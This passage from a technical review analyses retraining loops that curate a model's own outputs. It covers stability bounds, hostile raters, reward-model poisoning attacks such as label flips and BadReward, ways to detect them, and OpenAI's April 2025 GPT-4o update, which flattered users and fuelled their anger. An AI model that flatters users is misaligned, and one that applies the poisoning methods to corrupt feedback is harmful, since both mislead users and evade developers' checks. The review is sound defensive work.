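In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which Wei and Zhang summarise as storing the samples from earlier generations and reusing them alongside real data. In a curated loop, accumulation on its own mostly delays the effect of curation. Suppose each round adds as many picks as there were real examples at the start, and the developer deletes nothing. Each new round then changes a smaller part of the training set, but the share of real data keeps falling. In the two-output model with honest raters and very large K, A reaches about 96% after 100 rounds, while the plain loop reaches that level in three. Accumulation would slow the effect of hostile raters just as much, but their old picks would stay in the training set after they had left.

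A model that exactly matches the real distribution reproduces it in an uncurated loop but not in a curated one, because the outputs raters pick differ from the real data as soon as they like some outputs more than others. Ferbach and colleagues therefore prove two weaker results for a curated loop that starts at the reference distribution.

Their first result is that honest raters still improve the model. In the notation used here, every later generation satisfies

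$$E_t[e^r] \;\ge\; E_{\text{ref}}[e^r] + \alpha^2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 2/3 and vanishes as α approaches 0, even though the plain loop (α = 0) eventually gains the most. So the bound is too low when the reference share is small. For very large K, Zhao and colleagues prove a better bound, which guarantees a long-run gain of $(1-\alpha)\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}[e^r]/e^{r_*}$ and grows as the reference share shrinks.

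The other result limits how far the model can stray from the reference data. If α is above 1 − 1/K, then in every generation

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-K(1-\alpha)}$$

This follows because the factor $H_t$ never exceeds K. If the current model gives an output at most M times its reference probability, the next model gives it at most α + K(1 − α)M times that probability. Over repeated retraining, the multiple never exceeds α/(1 − K(1 − α)). With four candidates and 80% reference data, no output can become more than four times as common as in the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues assume honest raters, but $H_t$ is at most K for any way of picking one candidate out of K, so the limit also holds under attack.

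One CIFAR-10 experiment used a classifier's confidence in its own answer as the reward, which had previously made the class proportions drift apart. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data in every generation, the classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off. The experiment included no hostile raters.

### How much reference data stability requires

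The earlier example with two exactly tied outputs showed that a tiny change in reward can move the plain loop's limit by a total variation distance of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues prove that near-ties are worse. If the starting model sometimes produces outputs whose reward is below the best by at most η, then some change in reward of size η moves the limit by a distance of 1, so the clean and changed loops end with no outputs in common.

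For example, suppose A's reward is 0.005 higher than B's. The plain loop eventually produces only A, but if someone raises B's apparent reward by 0.01, the loop eventually produces only B. Where near-ties of every size exist, even an arbitrarily small change can have this effect. But if a single best output leads all others by 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the limit.

The theorem describes the limit, which a real loop may never approach. With very large K and an even start, each loop in this example takes more than 900 rounds to produce its favourite 99% of the time. For a developer who plans five generations, an error of 0.01 matters little, but an error of 1 would matter within a round or two.

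Reference data removes this instability if there is enough of it. To see why, suppose two models are a total variation distance d apart. It is then possible to draw one output from each so that they coincide with probability 1 − d. Draw K such pairs, and the two sets of candidates differ with probability at most Kd. If the sets are identical, the same rater makes the same pick. One round of curation therefore multiplies the distance by at most K, and mixing in the reference data multiplies it by 1 − α. The combined factor is

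$$\rho = K(1-\alpha)$$

If ρ is below 1, any two starting models move closer together every round. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the loop then has exactly one limit, which depends on the reference data, their share and the raters, but not on the starting model. ρ is below 1 when α > 1 − 1/K, the same condition as for the ceiling above. The share of reference data must therefore exceed 50% with two candidates, 75% with Midjourney's four, and 90% with ten.

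This also means the effects of an attack fade once it ends. With four candidates and 80% reference data, ρ is 0.8, so at most 11% of the attack's effect remains ten rounds later.

The threshold is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below it. Their own result for infinitely many candidates suggests that the threshold is often much too strict. In that case, any positive reference share is enough, provided the reference data sometimes contains the best-liked outputs and no output's weight is too close to zero. The limit then has the form

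$$p_*(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(x)}/c}$$

where c is the average of $e^r$ in the limit itself. The required share thus climbs towards 100% as K grows and drops to almost nothing when K is infinite. The proof for infinite K compares distributions by the ratios of their probabilities instead of by total variation distance, so the jump probably comes from the method of proof.

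The two-output model with K = 2 supports the same conclusion. If 5% of each training set is reference data, split evenly between A and B, raising the share of malicious raters from 49% to 51% lowers A's long-run share from 55% to 45%. Without reference data, the same change switches the long-run output from only A to only B. With only honest raters, A still reaches 95%, so users lose little. In this model, a tenth of the reference data that the theorem calls for is enough to remove the sudden switch. Whether that holds for realistic models is unknown.

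### Limits on the damage

For α above the threshold, Zhao and colleagues also limit the effect of a changed reward. If the reward of every output changes by at most η, the clean and the changed loop never differ, in any generation, by a total variation distance of more than

$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)}$$

The distance between the two loops also never exceeds 1 − α, for any K, α or attack. Both loops contain the same reference data, so only the remaining share of 1 − α can differ.

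The theorem improves on the simple argument only if η is below 4(1 − ρ)/K. With four candidates and 80% reference data, the theorem's limit equals η and the simple argument's is 0.2. So the theorem helps only when rewards change by less than 0.2, which alters the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most 1.5. Reversing the honest raters' 3-to-1 preference in the two-output model requires a change of 1.1.

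The theorem also covers only a fixed change in reward, whereas the change that malicious raters cause depends on how often the model produces each output. In the two-output model with 30% malicious raters and very large K, the combined raters act as if A's reward were 0.41 higher than B's when the model produces equal amounts of A and B. When it produces 90% A, they act as if the two rewards were equal. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, but malicious votes for B have more effect when B is rare.

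The comparison of paired candidates can be adapted to malicious raters directly. In each round, honest raters make a share 1 − φ of the picks and pass on at most K times the existing distance between the loops. Malicious raters make the rest, and in the worst case all of their picks differ from the clean loop's. The distance between the attacked and the clean loop therefore never exceeds

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\rho}$$

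when ρ is below 1. This bound doesn't come from the papers. It holds even if the attackers change tactics every round, and it is always below 1 − α unless every rater is malicious.

| Candidates K | Reference share α | Limit at φ = 10% | Limit at φ = 30% | Limit at φ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

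The 10% and 30% columns apply only if raters make the picks themselves. When a reward model trained on partly flipped labels makes all the picks, as in Wei and Zhang's experiments, every pick may differ from what it would have been with clean labels, so only the last column is safe to use.

### Stability without alignment

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reference data is essential for stability and robustness in these retraining loops. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough to defend against hostile curation. Both conclusions hold, because the first is about whether real data is needed and the second is about whether it is sufficient against hostile curation.

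Wei and Zhang start with a lower bound on the genuine users' average reward when the loop begins at the real distribution. For very large K, their recursion gives in the long run

$$E_t[e^r] \;\ge\; E_{\text{ref}}[e^r] + \varphi\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, c, \qquad c = \min_i \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_i[e^r, e^{\tilde r}]}{E_i[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

where the minimum runs over all generations. The published lemma has 1/α in place of (1 − α)/α, although the sum in its proof gives the latter. It also omits the division by $E_i[e^{\tilde r}]$, so its value would change if someone added a constant to the malicious reward, which affects no pick. Neither slip changes the sign of the term, and their argument depends only on the sign. If c is positive, the users end up better off than with the real data alone, and if it is negative, that guarantee is gone.

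A negative term lowers the guaranteed minimum reward, but the defence can still work, because the derivation leaves out all the progress that honest raters make. In the two-output model with half reference data, evenly split, the average genuine weight starts at 2. With 30% malicious raters, the lower bound is 1.84, but the weight rises to 2.16. If all raters are malicious, the bound is 1.50 and the weight falls to 1.63. The covariance has the same sign in both cases, so, as in the plain loop, its sign doesn't show whether the weight will rise or fall.

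The experiments are better evidence. Wei and Zhang repeated their CIFAR-10 attack with varying amounts of real photographs mixed into each generation. The ten classes moved back towards the equal proportions they have in the real data, but the model did not move towards the airplanes that the simulated users liked best.

The result was the same with artificial data in which points form eight clusters on a circle. The simulated users preferred points far from one of the clusters, and the attacker could flip half of the labels. Large amounts of real data restored the eight clusters, but not the users' preference among them.

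Judged by users' preferences, the defence fails, but it still achieves a considerable recovery. A balanced model averages a reward of 5.5, while the horses and ships that dominated under attack earn 3 or less. There is no comparison with a retraining loop without corrupted feedback that uses the same share of real photographs. That loop would also stay closer to the real distribution than one trained without real photographs, so the attack does not account for all of the shortfall in airplanes.

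The two-output model makes that comparison possible. The table shows A's long-run share for very large K and an evenly split reference set.

| Malicious share φ | No reference data | α = 20% | α = 50% | α = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 86% | 68% | 56% |
| 30% | 90% | 69% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 32% | 44% |

Using half reference data limits A's gains as much as its losses. From a starting share of 50%, A can fall only to 32% if all raters are hostile and rise only to 68% if all are honest. The mixture also never changes which group wins, since A ends above 50% whenever honest raters are in the majority and below 50% whenever they are not.

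A small share of reference data can even widen the gap between the attacked and the clean loop. Without reference data, 30% malicious raters reduce A's share by ten percentage points, and with 20% reference data they reduce it by 17. The reference data adds new B's to every generation, so malicious raters always have some to vote for, and honest raters never leave A with almost no competition.

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between an attacked loop and a clean loop that use the same reference data. This distance is small when both loops stay near the reference distribution. They define "superalignment" as a loop's average of $e^{r+\varepsilon}$, where ε is the raters' random variation, staying above its starting value while small changes in reward have small effects. A loop that raised A from 50% to 51% and stopped there could meet this definition. Wei and Zhang ask whether the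 model ends up producing what users like best, and reference data generally moves the model away from that outcome.

The size of this drawback depends on what the reference data contains. If A makes up 80% of it instead of 50%, and α is again 50%, A's share settles at 88% when all raters are honest, 81% when 30% are malicious, and 54% even when all are malicious. A developer who has trustworthy evidence of what users want can therefore build it into the reference data, which malicious raters can't change. Ordinary real data, such as photographs, doesn't protect users' preferences in this way because it doesn't record which pictures people would choose.

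### When users' tastes follow the model

These results all assume that genuine users have fixed preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, users gradually come to like what the model shows them. Each output has a list of features, and a vector describes how much users currently like each feature. An output's reward r, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how well its features match that vector. Users pick an output with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r}$, so a larger τ makes their choices more consistent. After each round, the preference vector moves a fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

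Without reference data, the model can end up permanently producing any single output, which users then like best. It converges to whichever output has a large enough early lead. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with τ = 5, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, the model ended up producing cats.

The paper does not model attackers, but lock-in makes the effects of corrupted feedback harder to undo. If hostile raters gave an output an early lead, users could come to prefer it, and their honest votes would then keep it ahead. Comparing the model with users' current tastes would not reveal the damage.

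Enough reference data again leads to a single end state, whatever the initial model and tastes. The proof requires

$$(1-\alpha)(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

$L_p$ limits how strongly a change in the model affects the picks, and $L_w$ does the same for a change in preferences. The term with $L_w$ is the penalty for letting preferences drift.

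At τ = 5, the sum of the two constants is so large that the condition allows only about one generated example in ten billion. Even if τ were almost zero, so that users picked nearly at random, at most a sixth of the data could be generated. The experiments used between 10% and 67% generated data, so the theorem doesn't cover any of them. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case and that larger shares of generated data may work in practice.

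The constants can be improved when users see few candidates. The paired-candidates argument shows that K can replace $L_p$, and τ/2 can replace $L_w$ because changing every candidate's reward by at most δ changes a rater's pick with probability at most δ/2. The condition then becomes (1 − α)(K + τ) < 1, which allows 14% generated data for K = 2 and τ = 5. The main experiments assumed infinitely many candidates, so this condition doesn't cover them either.

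With 90% real photographs, the experimental loop behaved as the theorem predicts. The classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether users started out preferring airplanes or cats. This mix protects the developer against lock-in, but users who want airplanes hardly get more of them than users who want cats do.

The researchers then treat the reference data as something to design. A developer names the classes to protect, sets a minimum share for each, and estimates what a reference example of each class costs. The method assumes the worst about the generated part of the training set, so the reference data alone must guarantee the minimums. For a class that the picks might drop entirely, this means

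$$\alpha \times \text{the class's share of the reference data} \;\ge\; \text{its minimum share}$$

For a given α, finding the cheapest reference data that meets all these conditions is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The developer solves it for a range of α values and keeps the cheapest solution.

In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to remain at least 8% of the output. Their reference images cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 for airplanes and automobiles. Users initially preferred airplanes. Each training set had 5,000 images. The table shows results after 20 rounds, with one run per setting.

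| Reference data | Generated share | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| All classes equal | 20% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed data met all four minimums and cost a third less than the balanced data that also met them. The balanced data at 50% was slightly cheaper but missed every minimum.

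However, the design's class mix looks very different from that of real data. With a reference share of 33%, each protected class needs about 24% of the reference images to guarantee 8% of the training set. The four protected classes therefore take up 97% of the reference images, and the published cost implies that the rest went to the two cheapest classes. That would leave birds, cats, deer and dogs with no guaranteed share.

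The guarantee was meant for drifting tastes, but it also defends against hostile raters because it makes no assumption about the picks. It follows from the minimum of α times the reference probability, so it applies in every generation and doesn't need the condition that fails at τ = 5. It does need a model that reproduces its training set accurately. The frogs ended at 8.4%, which leaves little room for error.

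### Keeping the reference data clean and current

These papers treat the reference data as correct, so the developer has to trust whoever supplies it. Taking it from the web is risky. Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, already contains generated ones. Wei and Zhang cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that attackers can insert poisoned examples into web-based datasets at little cost.

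Suppose a developer collects new reference data from the web before every round, and 10% of it is pictures that the loop's users selected and posted. A nominal reference share of 80% is then actually 72%, which is below the 75% that the stability theorem requires with four candidates.

Deliberate poisoning is more serious, because the developer adds the poisoned examples again in every generation. If an attacker replaces a share c of the reference data, the argument with paired candidates limits the shift in the loop's end state to

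$$\frac{\alpha\, c}{1-\rho}$$

With four candidates and 80% reference data, replacing a fraction c of the reference collection could shift the output by up to 4c, so replacing 1% could shift it by up to four percentage points. An attacker who can't get past the rater checks may find the reference collection a better target.

A developer can avoid the web by using the first model's own outputs as reference data, which Zhao and colleagues allow. This costs almost nothing and gives outsiders no new way in, but every later generation inherits the first model's faults. A stored collection of checked real examples has a similar drawback because it goes out of date. If users come to want a style that the reference data lacks and α is 80%, at most a fifth of the output can ever be in that style.

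Updating the collection solves this, but the developer must check the new material. The same limit applies to how far a clean or poisoned update can shift the end state, so a developer who replaces 1% of the collection each round can expect gradual change. In the cost model of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, the developer collects new reference examples every round and pays for finding, labelling and verifying them. Rare material, such as text in under-represented languages, costs more, and mistakes in it are the hardest to notice because fewer people can check it.

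Meeting the stability condition also takes many reference images. With four candidates, it would require more than 75,000 alongside the 25,000 images that Wei and Zhang's loop selected per round, and CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000. A developer with too few could repeat them or give them more weight in training, but any images the checkers got wrong would then have more influence on the model too.

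## Checking the reward model between rounds

In Wei and Zhang's loop, a single reward model picks every training image, so the developer can inspect that model instead of thousands of votes and images. The check should come after the model is retrained on the latest votes and before it selects any data. If the model fails the check, the developer can go back to an earlier version.

A developer can check

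- how often the reward model agrees with trusted people,
- how it differs from the previous reward model,
- which features of the outputs it rewards, and
- which preference pairs influenced it most.

### How many trusted comparisons a test needs

A trusted set is a small collection of comparisons labelled by people the developer has reason to trust. The reward model's accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the higher reward. Even a perfect reward model would score below 100%, because people are not consistent. In the two-output model, honest raters prefer A 75% of the time, so a reward model that always ranks A first matches 75% of their labels.

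Suppose the developer knows that the accuracy should be $p_0$ and wants to notice a fall to $p_1$. A one-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects the fall 80% of the time needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

comparisons. For a starting accuracy of 75%, this gives:

| Accuracy falls to | Trusted comparisons needed |
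|---|---|
| 65% | 120 |
| 70% | 480 |
| 73% | 2,900 |
| 74% | 11,700 |
| 74.5% | 46,600 |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the work. A few hundred labels per round are affordable for most developers, and tens of thousands are not.

Repeating the test every round also makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate per round, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten clean rounds is 40%. Lowering the rate to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a fall to 70% then takes 900 comparisons instead of 480.

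The formula treats the correct accuracy as known, but even a sound reward model becomes less accurate as retraining makes the outputs more alike. An old trusted set avoids this drift, but it tests the reward model on outputs that the current model no longer produces.

### Errors confined to rare prompts

An attack on a narrow topic barely changes the reward model's overall accuracy. Suppose 1% of prompts concern one topic, and the attack reverses the model's rankings only on that topic. Its accuracy on the topic falls from 75% to 25%, but its overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.5%. To detect that overall drop, the developer needs the 46,600 comparisons in the last row of the table.

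If the developer knew the topic, eight comparisons would be enough to tell a reversed reward model from a sound one. A sound model gets three or fewer right only 3% of the time, while a reversed one does 89% of the time.

A developer who doesn't know which topic the attacker chose can test many. With 1,000 topics, keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% takes about 22 comparisons per topic, or 22,000 in total. That is less than half as many as the average test needs, and it also identifies the affected topic. However, the attacker can choose a topic that isn't on the list, such as the invented animal in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

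### Scoring both reward models on the same items

Comparing the new reward model with the previous one on the same items takes much less work than labeling every item, because trusted people need to label only the items on which the two models disagree. If both models predict the same winner, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy.

In the earlier example of an attack on 1% of prompts, suppose ordinary retraining also changes the predicted winner in another 1% of comparisons, for better as often as for worse. The two reward models then disagree on 2% of items, and the old one is right in 62.5% of those. Detecting this takes about 4,900 items, but only the 100 or so on which the models disagree need a trusted label.

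The reduction in labels depends on how much honest retraining changes the reward model's predictions. If it changes 10% of them instead of 1%, the test needs about 27,000 items and 3,000 labels, still far fewer than 46,600 labels.

Grouping the disagreements by topic can help before anyone labels them. In the first version of the example, the two reward models disagree on every comparison within the attacked topic and on about 1% of the others. Such a cluster could come from an attack or from a real change in taste, so someone still has to look at it.

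Comparing a reward model with the previous version can't reveal a fault that both share, and a slow attack may change little in any one round. The developer should therefore also keep the first reward model that passed a thorough check and compare later ones with it. In either comparison, the total size of the change is a poor sign of corruption, because Wei and Zhang's attack is designed to keep the corrupted reward model's scores close to the genuine ones on the current outputs.

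### Looking at the features it rewards

Two reward models can have similar accuracy even if one prefers an answer because it is correct and the other because it is long. One way to look for such differences is SAFER, which uses a sparse autoencoder to translate a reward model's internal activity into readable features.

To find the features that matter, Shi and colleagues add up each feature's activity over all preferred answers ($h^+$) and all rejected answers ($h^-$), then calculate

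$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant C is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then gives a safety rating from 1 to 5 to the features with the largest scores in either direction. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. On 500 randomly chosen features, human annotators matched GPT-4o's rating more than 80% of the time and never differed from it by more than two points.

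They then tested how much damage a few well-chosen flips could do. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller reward model (about a billion parameters) on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. "Targeted" flips reverse the pairs with the highest safety scores.

| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
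| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.1% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

A developer who tested only ordinary chat would have seen nothing wrong with the last reward model, and might even have preferred it. About twenty trusted comparisons on safety would usually have revealed the problem. A cruder attack, which flipped the 5% of pairs selected using the reward model's own scores, lowered safety to 77.7% and chat to 57.5%, so almost any test would detect it.

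The method had a smaller effect when used for repair. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%. Removing random pairs gave between 91.2% and 93.0%, so the gain is only somewhat larger than the variation between runs. A larger reward model, with about three billion parameters, improved from 94.9% to 96.5%.

The autoencoder also has to be adapted to the subject being audited. When Shi and colleagues trained it on general text without adapting it to safety data, removing 4% of the pairs lowered safety accuracy to 90.3%. An audit for flattery or image preferences would need its own data and a separate decision about which features are acceptable. All these results come from training a reward model once, so they don't show whether the features keep their meaning when the model is retrained repeatedly.

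### Tracing a fault to the training pairs

Once a check fails, the developer needs to know which votes caused it. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. For preference pair i, the influence on the trusted set is

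$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, and training on that pair moves the reward model's weights in the opposite direction. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the whole trusted set. H describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If $I_i$ is positive, counting pair i more heavily in training would make the reward model fit the trusted labels worse.

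Unlike Trim's impact score, influence has a sign, because the trusted set defines which direction is harmful.

The gradient for one pair takes up 160 megabytes even when training adjusts only a small part of the model, so 15,000 pairs would take up 2.4 terabytes. Min, Lee and colleagues compress each gradient to 256 kilobytes, or about 4 gigabytes in total, while roughly preserving the products used in the formula. They also use an approximation that avoids inverting H. Together, the two changes make the calculation about 2.5 times as fast as earlier methods.

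The tests used reward models trained on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness ratings. One version had 6.6% of its labels flipped to favour longer answers, and another had 4.2% flipped to favour sycophantic ones, meaning answers that flatter or agree with the user regardless of the facts. The trusted set for finding the length bias had 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was also short. For sycophancy, 171 comparisons with helpful, objective answers were enough. Influence identified the flipped pairs better than every alternative tested, including GPT-4o and several outlier detectors.

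The method was also applied to the original dataset, where human annotators examined 100 of the pairs it flagged and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Deleting every flagged pair would therefore discard roughly as many good labels as bad ones. The method is better used to choose which pairs trusted people should recheck.

The researchers built both trusted sets to reveal a bias they already suspected. If a set had no sycophantic answers, or no comparisons on the attacked topic, the harmful pairs would have little influence on it in either direction. It is therefore easier to use influence to find the cause of a known fault than to discover an unknown fault.

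### A false reward without false labels

An attacker can corrupt a reward model even if every rater answers honestly. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for image generators with an attack called BadReward. The attacker contributes pictures that look ordinary to people but that the reward model's image-processing component represents as if they showed something else. Raters prefer these pictures for their visible quality, and the reward model learns to reward that other content.

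The attack targets particular prompts. One version makes the reward model score pictures of strawberries higher when a prompt mentions fruit, and another does the same for bald men when a prompt mentions a CEO. The researchers added about 900 poisoned pairs, a rate of 2%, to about 44,900 honest ones. Across six such targets and two reward models, the clean versions scored the picture with the target content higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs, compared with 88% to 100% for the poisoned versions.

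They then trained two image generators, using either a poisoned reward model or the poisoned pairs directly. Strawberries appeared in 6% to 9% of fruit pictures from the clean generators and 79% to 97% of those from the attacked ones. On 1,920 ordinary prompts, two automatic scores for image appeal and fit to the prompt changed by no more than 0.6%. On the targeted prompts, the same scores fell by 3% to 6%.

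The scores on ordinary prompts measure the generators' pictures rather than the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but they are strong evidence that a corrupted reward can leave a generator looking normal on prompts the attack doesn't target. The attack requires access to the image component the developer uses, and its success depends on what the generator can already draw. An attempt to turn cats into anime drawings failed on one generator, which produced them in only 2% of cases with the poisoned reward model.

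The usual filters gave little protection. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on the training pairs. The best caught 6.4% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1% of clean ones, and 23.8% when set to flag 5%. Three annotators reviewed each of 120 poisoned pairs. They preferred the altered picture in 92% of cases and reported something odd in under 1%. When the target was blood, an output filter built to detect disturbing images cut its appearance from 62% to 4% of the generators' pictures. For harmless targets such as strawberries, output filters made almost no difference.

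Comparing successive reward models would be more likely to reveal the poisoning. With one of the two designs, the clean reward model preferred the strawberry picture in 56% of fruit pairs and the poisoned one preferred it in all of them, so the two disagree on the other 44%. The developer would only need to include some fruit prompts and notice where the disagreements cluster.

### When raters pick directly

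Some platforms have no reward model to inspect, because each user's pick goes straight into the training set. The developer can instead test the raters as a group by planting comparisons whose answers trusted people have already agreed on. This takes far fewer answers per person than using such comparisons to weight individual accounts, as described earlier.

The table of sample sizes applies here too. In the two-output model with K = 2, a malicious share of 10% lowers A's win rate in mixed pairs from 75% to 70%, which takes about 480 planted comparisons to detect. A 1% share lowers it to 74.5% and takes 46,600 comparisons to detect, while a 30% share takes only 56. As with checks on individual accounts, the test fails if attackers recognise the planted comparisons. It also fails to detect BadReward, because the raters in that attack are honest.

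Ordinary picks also provide evidence if the platform stores the candidates users rejected. The developer can then compare how common a feature is among the outputs shown and among those chosen. If A makes up half of the outputs shown, it makes up 62.5% of those chosen when all raters are honest, but only 55% when 30% of raters are malicious.

This gap depends on the model as well as the raters. When the model produces 90% A, A makes up 94.5% or 91.8% of the picks, although the raters' behaviour hasn't changed. The developer should therefore look only at pairs that contain both options and calculate how often A wins. That rate is 75% or 60%, depending on the raters, whether the model is evenly split or produces 90% A. Among 25,000 picks from an evenly split model, about 12,500 come from such pairs, which is enough to detect a malicious share of 2% without asking anyone extra questions.

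The calculation still requires a trusted estimate of how often A should win. A developer who used the previous round's rate could not tell a change in users' tastes from an attack. The developer can separate the two by having trusted people judge a sample of the same candidates, shown exactly as users saw them. When K is above 2, the number of copies of each option also affects the outcome, so both groups must judge the same complete sets.

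These checks happen before training, when an attack is still only a set of suspicious votes. They can't detect a difference in a feature that nobody measures.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user feedback distorted ChatGPT's behaviour, but the model still passed most checks. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

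OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing mixture of rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

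For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The flattering answer wins once user ratings make up more than a third of the mixture. If their share starts at zero, either of two changes that each add 20 percentage points would leave the honest answer ahead, but both together would raise the share to 40% and make the flattering answer win.

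OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

The company launched the update because of the positive user results, and later said this was a mistake. The user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If people reward flattery when they rate single answers, they will also favour a flattering model in a trial. A check on feedback needs a different source of judgement, and only the expert testers provided one here.

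OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, had already blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. After its fuller review, OpenAI said it would

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process,
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials look good,
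- give more weight to hands-on testing, and
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

This is the shared bias described at the start, and no attacker was involved. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes. It doesn't isolate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed or show what repeated retraining on those ratings would have done.

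### When the model supplies its reward model's training data

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can worsen its errors rather than correct them, even though people then judge the outputs it wrongly favours. The generative model moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Those outputs then dominate the next set of comparisons and determine what the reward model learns. Gauthier et al. call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

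The ordinary loop treats the reward model as fixed while it selects outputs. Gauthier and colleagues calculate what would change if the selection also took account of its effect on the next reward model. Each output's reward gains an extra term:

$$\tilde r(x) = r(x) + \langle g, I(x)\rangle$$

Here, the influence function I(x) gives the change in the reward model's weights from training on x. The vector g is the direction of weight change that would raise the average reward. An output loses points if honest feedback on it would lower later rewards, which tends to happen when the reward model currently overrates it.

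The exact term is too expensive for a large model. For numerical ratings, a simpler version selects outputs by

$$r(x) - \gamma\,\big(r(x)-U(x)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(x)\rVert^2$$

where U is the genuine reward, γ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how easily training changes the reward for x. Suppose output A has a genuine reward of 4 and an estimate of 4.5, while B has a genuine reward of 3 and an estimate of 5. An ordinary loop picks B. With γ = 0.5 and a last factor of 1, the corrected scores are 4.25 for A and 4 for B, so the loop picks A.

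Developers need a reward model because they don't know U. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the reward model's error from the change between its last two versions. If the latest training lowered an output's reward, the reward model probably overrated that output, so the correction lowers its score further.

Their test with language models closely resembles curated retraining. In each of 500 iterations, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight answers to a prompt. A reward model chose one, the language model trained on it, and a fixed copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied new preference labels for the reward model. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

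| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preference labels, against the ordinary loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from reward-model changes, against the ordinary loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

A real developer could obtain only the second result, because the correction behind the first uses the labelling model during selection. The second result is modest, a 52.5% win rate if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 reflects variation among the questions but not between training runs.

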